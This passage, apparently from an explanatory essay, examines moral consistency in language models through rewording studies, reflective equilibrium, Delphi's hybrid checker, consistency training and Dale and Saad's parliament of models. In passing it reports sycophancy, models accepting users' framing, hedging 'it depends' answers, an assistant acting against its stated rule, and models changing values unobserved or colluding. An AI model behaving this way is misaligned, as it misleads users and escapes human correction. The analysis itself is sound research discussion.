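Madur's test also included ten pairs of questions that described the same case in different words. Every model gave matching verdicts on at least nine of the ten, with or without reasoning. Madur concludes that rewording affects these models much less than earlier research suggested.

Ten pairs are too few to show that a model's verdicts are stable. If a model's true flip rate were 7.5%, the average for surface edits in the forum study, it would still match on nine or ten pairs about 83% of the time. Across all five of Madur's models in both modes, 94 of 100 comparisons matched, a flip rate of 6%. The two studies therefore agree fairly well, although Madur's seems to show near-perfect stability and the forum study has "fragility" in its title. Madur's models also had only two possible verdicts, compared with five in the forum study,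 so they had fewer ways to change their answer.

At the other extreme, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78% within a single ethical theory. They tested three fairly small open models on four scenarios. For each scenario, they wrote three prompts in the spirit of each of these theories: utilitarianism, deontology (which judges acts by rules and duties) and virtue ethics (which judges acts by the character they express). They used a language model to help turn the replies into statements of formal logic, then checked each pair for conflicts.

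The 78% figure comes from one scenario under deontology, in which seven of nine pairs of replies conflicted. Across the whole study, the published figures for each scenario add up to 19 conflicts in 108 pairs, or about 18%. The rate was 25% for deontology, 19% for utilitarianism and 8% for virtue ethics.

The prompts also differed in more than wording. In the scenario with the highest rate, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. One prompt says that the lie violates a universal duty to tell the truth, and another says that telling the truth would put a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. Both end with "Is this morally correct?", but "this" is the lie in the first prompt and telling the truth in the second, so a person could consistently answer "no" to both.

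Some of the utilitarian prompts contain conflicting factual claims. In one prompt about library funding, money for small rural branches would do more good than money for city branches. In another, spreading the money evenly would reduce total library use. A utilitarian should respond differently to these claims, because under utilitarianism the right choice depends on the consequences.

The study also defines conflict broadly. In the researchers' example from the dementia scenario, the answer depends on motives and consequences in one reply, and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Nokhiz and colleagues treat the replies as inconsistent because these two conditions are not equivalent. Most readers would probably see two incomplete descriptions of the same view, especially as both replies describe the lie as possibly compassionate. The researchers also published no baseline from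 repeating the same prompt, so the models might have produced some of these conflicts without any change of wording.

The study shows that a prompt arguing for one side can sway small models, which is a problem for anyone who asks a chatbot to settle a quarrel. Changing a verdict because of a synonym is a different fault, and an audit should measure the two separately. For Ana's assistant, one set of tests could reword "my friend called while I was working" without adding anything, and another could add "and I know I should have answered". Each set would need its own flip rate, with the same noise baseline subtracted from both.

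## Correcting inconsistency, and deciding how much to correct

An audit can show that an assistant gives conflicting verdicts, but not which verdict the developer should change. In the OMIT tests, prompting models to state a moral principle before answering made most of them more consistent. But a model can state a different principle for every question, and it can apply a bad principle as consistently as a good one.

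Philosophers use a more thorough method, reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their judgements about cases and their general principles until the two agree. Jiang and colleagues built a partial version of it into an extended form of Delphi.

### Adjusting judgements and principles to each other

In 1951, the philosopher John Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". As Jiang and colleagues describe it, a philosopher would present a variety of moral cases to different people and look for patterns in their judgements that reveal their underlying values. Rawls never carried this out, and Jiang and colleagues see Delphi as a way to do so with modern data and computing power. In this procedure, the judgements are the evidence that the principles have to fit.

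Rawls gave principles a larger role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He argued that, in ethical theory, people should sometimes change a principle because it conflicts with common sense, and sometimes reject a common belief because it conflicts with justice.

Ana could apply the later method to her labels like this:

1. She judges that it is rude to ignore a friend's call, but fine to ignore one while she puts her daughter to bed.
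2. She tries the principle that friends are entitled to an answer whenever they call. It fits her first judgement but not her second. She is surer of the second, so she changes the principle: friends are entitled to an answer by the end of the day.
3. She tests the new principle on a friend who calls from a hospital at noon. It allows her to wait until evening, which seems wrong, so she adds an exception for emergencies.
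4. She realises that the principle also covers an unemployed friend whose calls she has felt free to ignore for weeks. She can't think of a difference that would justify this, so she gives up the judgement and keeps the principle.

She revised the principle in the second and third steps and a judgement in the fourth. Later cases might lead her to revise either again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* calls this method the dominant one in moral and political philosophy. In the narrow version, people look only for principles that fit the judgements they already have. In the standard version, wide reflective equilibrium, they also consider rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them.

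Philosophers disagree about which judgements to start from. Some would include everything a person believes. The mainstream view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Rawls, includes only considered judgements, those people make when they are reasonably well informed and in a good position to decide. Many training labels would probably not qualify. For example, a worker who labels "ignoring a friend's call" knows nothing about the friend, the call or the reason for ignoring it.

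### Whether the method only tidies up prejudice

A landlord who thinks it is fine to turn away Roma tenants might adopt the principle that owners may refuse anyone from a group they distrust. The principle fits the judgement, but adopting it only makes the landlord's prejudice more systematic.

Millgram (2014), in *Some Uses of Reflective Equilibrium*, notes that critics have long complained that reflective equilibrium is too conservative. He finds it plausible that philosophers moved from the narrow version to the wide one partly to avoid this complaint. The wide version puts more pressure on the landlord by requiring them to consider the principle that owners should judge tenants by their own conduct. But if the arguments for that principle don't persuade the landlord, the landlord will still be prejudiced.

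Using only considered judgements won't necessarily remove prejudice, because people can hold a prejudice calmly and after long thought. Careful thought also doesn't always make judgements more consistent. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiment, telling people to reflect did not reduce the influence of the order in which they saw the trolley cases.

Knight defends the method in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* by arguing that nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so any justification has to appeal to human judgement somewhere. This is a strong reply to someone who wants to do without moral judgements, but it leaves open whose judgements to use. For example, a company that asks only landlords to revise its labels on housing may get consistent labels that tenants would find outrageous.

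Another hope is that AI models will find the coherent view by themselves. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* quotes a 2024 remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that true statements form a fairly simple web, which lies don't fit into. If so, a model could learn the truth from partly inconsistent data by working out what fits together. This is more plausible for geography than for ethics. Honesty and kindness may both matter without any system that determines how much each should count, and Sunstein and colleagues doubted that people have an underlying system of moral intuitions to uncover. The landlord's views also fit together, so checking for coherence alone would not reveal what is wrong with them.

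### Delphi's hybrid version

The hybrid version gives Delphi some principles to set against the judgements it learned from. Jiang and colleagues illustrate it with "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi had classed as neutral. The system works in four steps:

1. It rewords the event and splits it into parts. The language model GPT-3 supplies the rewordings, and a program uses words such as "because", "by" and "for" to separate the main act, "mass genocide", from its purpose, "achieve a greater good".
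2. It collects verdicts. Delphi judges the original event, the rewordings and the parts. Another program applies rules based on ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". To find out which principles are relevant, it uses COMET, a model trained on everyday knowledge, to predict the event's causes and effects, then counts the morally important words in the predictions.
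3. It marks each pair of verdicts that conflict, such as "neutral" for the event and "negative" for the same event in other words.
4. It chooses which verdicts to keep, then takes a majority vote among them.

For the genocide example, the system collected 11 verdicts:

| Source | What it judged | Verdict | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | "Mass genocide for greater good" (the original) | Neutral | 3 |
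| Delphi | "Mass genocide in the name of the greater good" | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | "Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" | Negative | 3 |
| Delphi | "Mass genocide" | Negative | 1 |
| Delphi | "Achieve a greater good" | Positive | 1 |
| Rules | Killing, impartiality and overall moral tone, with two versions of each rule | Six negatives | 1 each |

The weights show how much each verdict counts in the fourth step. Jiang and colleagues chose them by seeing what worked on practice data. The system looks for the set of verdicts with the highest score:

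score = total weight of the verdicts it keeps + number of conflicting pairs of which it keeps at most one

Suppose the neutral verdict conflicts with all nine negative ones, and there are no other conflicts. Keeping everything scores 17, since the weights add up to 17 and every conflict remains. Keeping the neutral verdict and dropping the nine negative ones scores 4 + 9 = 13. Dropping only the neutral verdict scores 14 + 9 = 23, the best of the three. The vote is then nine to one, and the final verdict is negative, as in the published result.

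In this example, a simple majority vote among all 11 verdicts would have given the same answer, so the extra verdicts were enough to correct the mistake without working out which of them conflicted. The formula also doesn't remove every contradiction. If two rewordings, each with a weight of 3, conflicted only with each other, the system would keep both, because keeping both would score 6 and dropping one would score 4.

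Jiang and colleagues tested the hybrid on morally charged queries from Delphi's public demonstration that had been difficult for Delphi. They took the majority verdict of five people as the correct answer. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on these queries and 2.0% lower on a sample from the Norm Bank. If both figures are percentage points, the hybrid would give more correct answers than Delphi overall only if more than about 35% of the queries were of the difficult kind.

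That calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious, but approving of genocide is far worse than objecting to ketchup on a salad. A developer could limit the hybrid's drawbacks by using it only for queries that involve killing or serious injury, provided that the system can recognise them reliably. The hybrid also makes mistakes easier to trace, because a person can see which verdicts and rules produced an answer and change a rule that causes problems.

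The system is an incomplete version of reflective equilibrium. It corrects one answer but changes neither Delphi nor the rules, so the next query about genocide starts from the same faulty verdict. Gert's principles are also meant to describe the moral system that thoughtful people already use in everyday life, so they are a poor check on a prejudice those people share. Jiang and colleagues say they chose Gert's principles to show that the approach is feasible, without endorsing them, and that other rules could replace them.

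The rules can also repeat Delphi's original mistake. One of them classes an event as neutral if its description suggests protecting life more strongly than killing. This gives a sensible answer about shooting a bear to save a child, but it might also class a massacre as neutral if the description dwells on the lives the killing will supposedly save.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose correcting the model itself. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it can't detect a conflict between two answers. They suggest adding a term that scores related answers together:

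training objective = usual objective + λ × average consistency score

In the simplest case, the consistency score is 0 if two answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. The number λ controls how much this score counts.

Some pairs of questions should get the same answer. If the assistant calls ignoring a friend "rude", it should still do so when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. For other pairs, the answer should change because the meaning of the question does. If the assistant answers "yes" to "Will you put the call through?", it should answer "no" to "Will you block the call?"

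Suppose the assistant says "rude" 90% of the time for one wording and 30% of the time for the other. Its answers will agree 34% of the time (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7), so the average consistency score is −0.66. Training could raise this to zero by making the assistant always say "rude" or always say "acceptable". The consistency term doesn't favour either, so the human labels in the usual objective have to determine which verdict the assistant learns.

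A training term that penalises conflicting answers can also erase real disagreement. If 60% of people call an act rude, a model that reproduces their split will output "rude" 60% of the time, whatever the wording. Its answers to two wordings will still conflict 48% of the time, and the term will push it towards giving one answer every time. A developer who wants to preserve the disagreement should compare the model's probabilities for the two wordings instead of individual answers. Here the probabilities are identical, so nothing would need correcting.

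Pres and colleagues acknowledge that a model could avoid contradictions by becoming too cautious to be useful, for example by answering "it depends" to every moral question. They therefore recommend combining consistency training with rewards for helpful and specific answers. They say they are not aiming for perfect consistency, and that researchers still need to find out when such training makes models too rigid. They also cite work by Africa and Mani in which consistency training worsened sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in models built for the experiment.

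The same approach can compare a model's behaviour with a description of it. Ana's employer might write a guideline that urgent calls should get through at any hour, ask the assistant what it would do with an urgent call at midnight, and then send it such a call. If the assistant gives the right answer but blocks the call, the company can train it to act as it said it would. This addresses the gap between judging and acting, but it relies on the guideline being right. If the rule were to block every call from an unknown number, an assistant could follow it with perfect consistency and still block the call from the hospital.

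### Steadier verdicts that were no better

*Consistency Is Not Validity* tests whether a more consistent model is also a better judge. In it, three Google DeepMind researchers took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and asked Gemma-4 4B, a small language model, to argue about each one from the standpoint of each of five moral theories. For each dilemma and theory, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. Arguments that won more comparisons earned a higher reward, with a deduction for length.

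The researchers then tested the model on tasks it had not been trained on. As an alternative to training, they gave the original model four chosen examples in its prompt.

| Result | Original model | After training | Original model with four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Gives hedged or indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
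| Accepts the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Training more than halved the effect of option order and made the advice much more direct. But the model accepted users' framing slightly more often, stayed about as sycophantic, and did slightly worse on the fables. Someone who tested only for order effects would have concluded that the model's moral judgement had improved.

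The model also used "must" and "should" more often, and "because" and "though" less. The paper suggests that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict learns to reach one, and that the easiest starting point is what the user has already assumed. The four examples fit this explanation, since they produced both the most direct advice and the greatest acceptance of users' framing. However, the researchers didn't check whether directness and acceptance of framing rose together during training, which would be a better test. The four examples also led the model to call 32 of 587 clear-cut cases impossible to resolve, compared with 5 without them.

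The experiment used one small model and ran each version of the training once. In two variations, one of which used artificial dilemmas instead of scenes from novels, verdicts again became steadier but judgement did not improve. A larger model's scores of the advice also showed a rise in acceptance of users' framing, but that model came from the same family as the small one, and no people checked the scores. The fable test is weak in that it allows only one correct moral for each story.

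The training did not make the model generally consistent. Its tendency to side with whichever party to a quarrel tells the story, which is also a form of inconsistency, hardly changed. When the trained model compared arguments written by people, swapping their order reversed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training. A developer therefore needs to specify which kind of consistency an assistant needs and test for it. *SaGE* (2024), an earlier benchmark, found that models' moral consistency was not directly related to their accuracy.

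### When inconsistency is justified

Some inconsistency may be worth keeping. In *Position*, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that, for each, it is sometimes reasonable and even desirable for a model to be inconsistent. They still regard consistency as a good default, and argue that a model should depart from it only for recognisable moral or contextual reasons, which it should make clear. Pres also co-wrote the paper, so one can support consistency training without believing that every inconsistency is a fault.

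Several conflicts that researchers have found in people and models could have a good explanation:

| What changes the verdict | When the change may be reasonable | When to correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Someone has learned a new fact or found a better argument | The answers alternate for no apparent reason |
| Wording | The new description suggests remorse, or leaves out a fact that matters | The new description means the same thing |
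| The user | Ana wants her friends' calls during dinner and Ben does not | The assistant trusts one user less because of an accent |
| The default | The outcomes are close, and doing harm seems worse than allowing it | One outcome is far worse than the other |

Stenseke and colleagues argue that benchmarks that treat every inconsistency as a fault are misguided and could do harm. Their concern is reasonable for some published tests. Nokhiz and colleagues, for example, counted conflicts between replies to prompts that made different factual claims. A model trained to avoid all such conflicts might learn to ignore the facts.

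However, permission to be inconsistent is easy to abuse. People can usually find some difference between two cases, and a chatbot can write a plausible paragraph about it in seconds. If Ana and Ben describe the same quarrel and the chatbot tells each that the other was at fault, a sensitive-sounding explanation makes matters worse. Consistent verdicts are also easier to predict and check, and they make it harder for users to reword a question until they get the answer they want.

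Some contradictions have no good explanation. Nokhiz and colleagues give an example about library funding, in which one reply describes equal access as a strict duty and another allows for a policy that compromises it. If the duty is strict, the second reply must be wrong. A model could avoid the contradiction by describing equal access as important but not absolute, which may have been the better answer all along.

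*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) treats how sensitive models should be to context as an open moral question. It describes three views: models should refuse to judge moral dilemmas, apply rules rigidly so that everyone can see how they decide, or weigh circumstances much as people do. Developers who take the third view must also decide which circumstances should count, and how much. The paper reports that developers can adjust a model's sensitivity by changing its internal activity, so they may be able to implement their decision.

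Different users may also want different answers to that question. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points to recent work that lets people set different targets for an AI system, instead of combining everyone's values into one target. Ana's and Ben's assistants could then treat the same call differently without either being faulty. This doesn't help when one assistant acts for both of them, for example by deciding whose meeting to interrupt.

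A developer can check whether a model's stated reason for treating two cases differently is the real one. Pres and colleagues describe a test in which researchers change the factor that a model's reasoning presented as decisive, then see whether its answer changes. Suppose the company finds 100 pairs of similar calls that its assistant treated differently. The assistant names a difference between the calls in 70 pairs and gives no explanation in the other 30. Testers remove the named difference from each of the 70 and ask again. In 50 pairs, the assistant now treats both calls alike, so the difference it named probably did matter. In the other 20, it still treats them differently, so the difference it named probably wasn't the real reason.

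People then have to judge the 50 reasons that passed. "The caller is in hospital" would be a good reason to put a call through. "The caller has a foreign name" might explain a blocked call just as accurately, but the company should correct it immediately.

### Judgements with a suspicious origin

Even a judgement whose reasons a person would accept after long reflection might come from an unreliable source. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, give the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia and then learns that the belief came from a pill designed to produce it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but the person no longer has a good reason to hold it.

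Philosophers who make evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to morality. They argue that natural selection shaped some or all of our moral values, and that it favours values that help organisms survive and reproduce, whether or not those values are true. They conclude that the values it shaped are unjustified. Some use the argument against particular values, such as the wish for retribution or the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Others use it against morality as a whole.

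If one of these arguments is right, none of the tests for consistency would reveal the problem. Evolution could have given nearly everyone the same mistaken intuition, and people would then express it reliably however a question was worded. Reflective equilibrium might preserve the intuition too, unless the people using the method considered where the intuition came from.

These arguments are controversial. Some philosophers object that the same reasoning would undermine many other beliefs we don't want to give up. But Dale and Saad point out that the arguments don't have to be sound to matter for AI. They might reasonably make people less confident in some values, and a capable AI might act on a bad version. For example, Ana's assistant might learn in training to reject prejudice against other species because such prejudice comes from tribal instincts. It might then use the same reasoning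 to reject the special importance of friends and family, which would leave it no reason to put her daughter's calls first.

Dale and Saad argue that keeping these arguments away from an AI probably wouldn't work. The premises are scattered through large collections of text, and a capable system could find them online or work them out. An AI that first came across the arguments after its release might change its values when nobody was testing it. Training it to accept every such argument would be dangerous, and people disagree too much about the right responses to supply a large set of model answers.

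Dale and Saad therefore recommend that developers err towards AI systems that change their values too little. Their reason is that a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe AI dangerous, but a correct response would not make a dangerous AI safe. This is persuasive as long as people can correct the AI later. However, such caution might make an AI trained on today's moral judgements keep today's prejudices for longer, so the developer also needs a procedure for revising those judgements.

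### A parliament of models

They propose reducing the risk by giving the power to act to a group of AI systems with different outlooks. The members vote, and the group acts only if a majority, or even every member, agrees. An argument that misleads one member may not mislead the others. Humans could veto decisions and replace or update members that make mistakes.

In a simple version of the test, three copies of GPT-4 would play a utilitarian, a believer in moral rules and a defender of common-sense morality. Researchers would show them invented evidence that people believe early death is bad only because of how humans evolved. The copies would then vote on whether to kill someone in return for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the person was hypothetical. A single vote against would pass the test. Dale and Saad suggest this experiment but don't report having run it.

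The protection depends on the members making different mistakes. If each of three members has a 10% chance of approving a harmful act, and their errors are independent, all three will approve it 0.1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will approve it 10% of the time, which is no better than using one model. Three copies of GPT-4 with different instructions had the same training, so their errors are likely to overlap.

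Letting the members debate could make their decisions easier to understand, but Dale and Saad warn that it could also lead to groupthink or collusion. They suggest that members could reason and vote separately, or that the parliament could have two chambers, one of which debates.

Requiring all three members to agree also blocks some good actions. If each member independently approves a good act 90% of the time, all three will approve it only 73% of the time. Dale and Saad accept that their approach suits situations where waiting is safe, and is much less appealing on a motorway or in combat.

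Requiring a group of models to agree before acting would also bias the system towards inaction, even if none of the models had that bias. If three models had to agree before Ana's assistant could change what happens to a call, the phone's default setting would apply whenever they disagreed, even if it sent a call from her daughter's school to voicemail. Before using such a group, the company would have to choose a safe default for each kind of call, which is itself a moral judgement.
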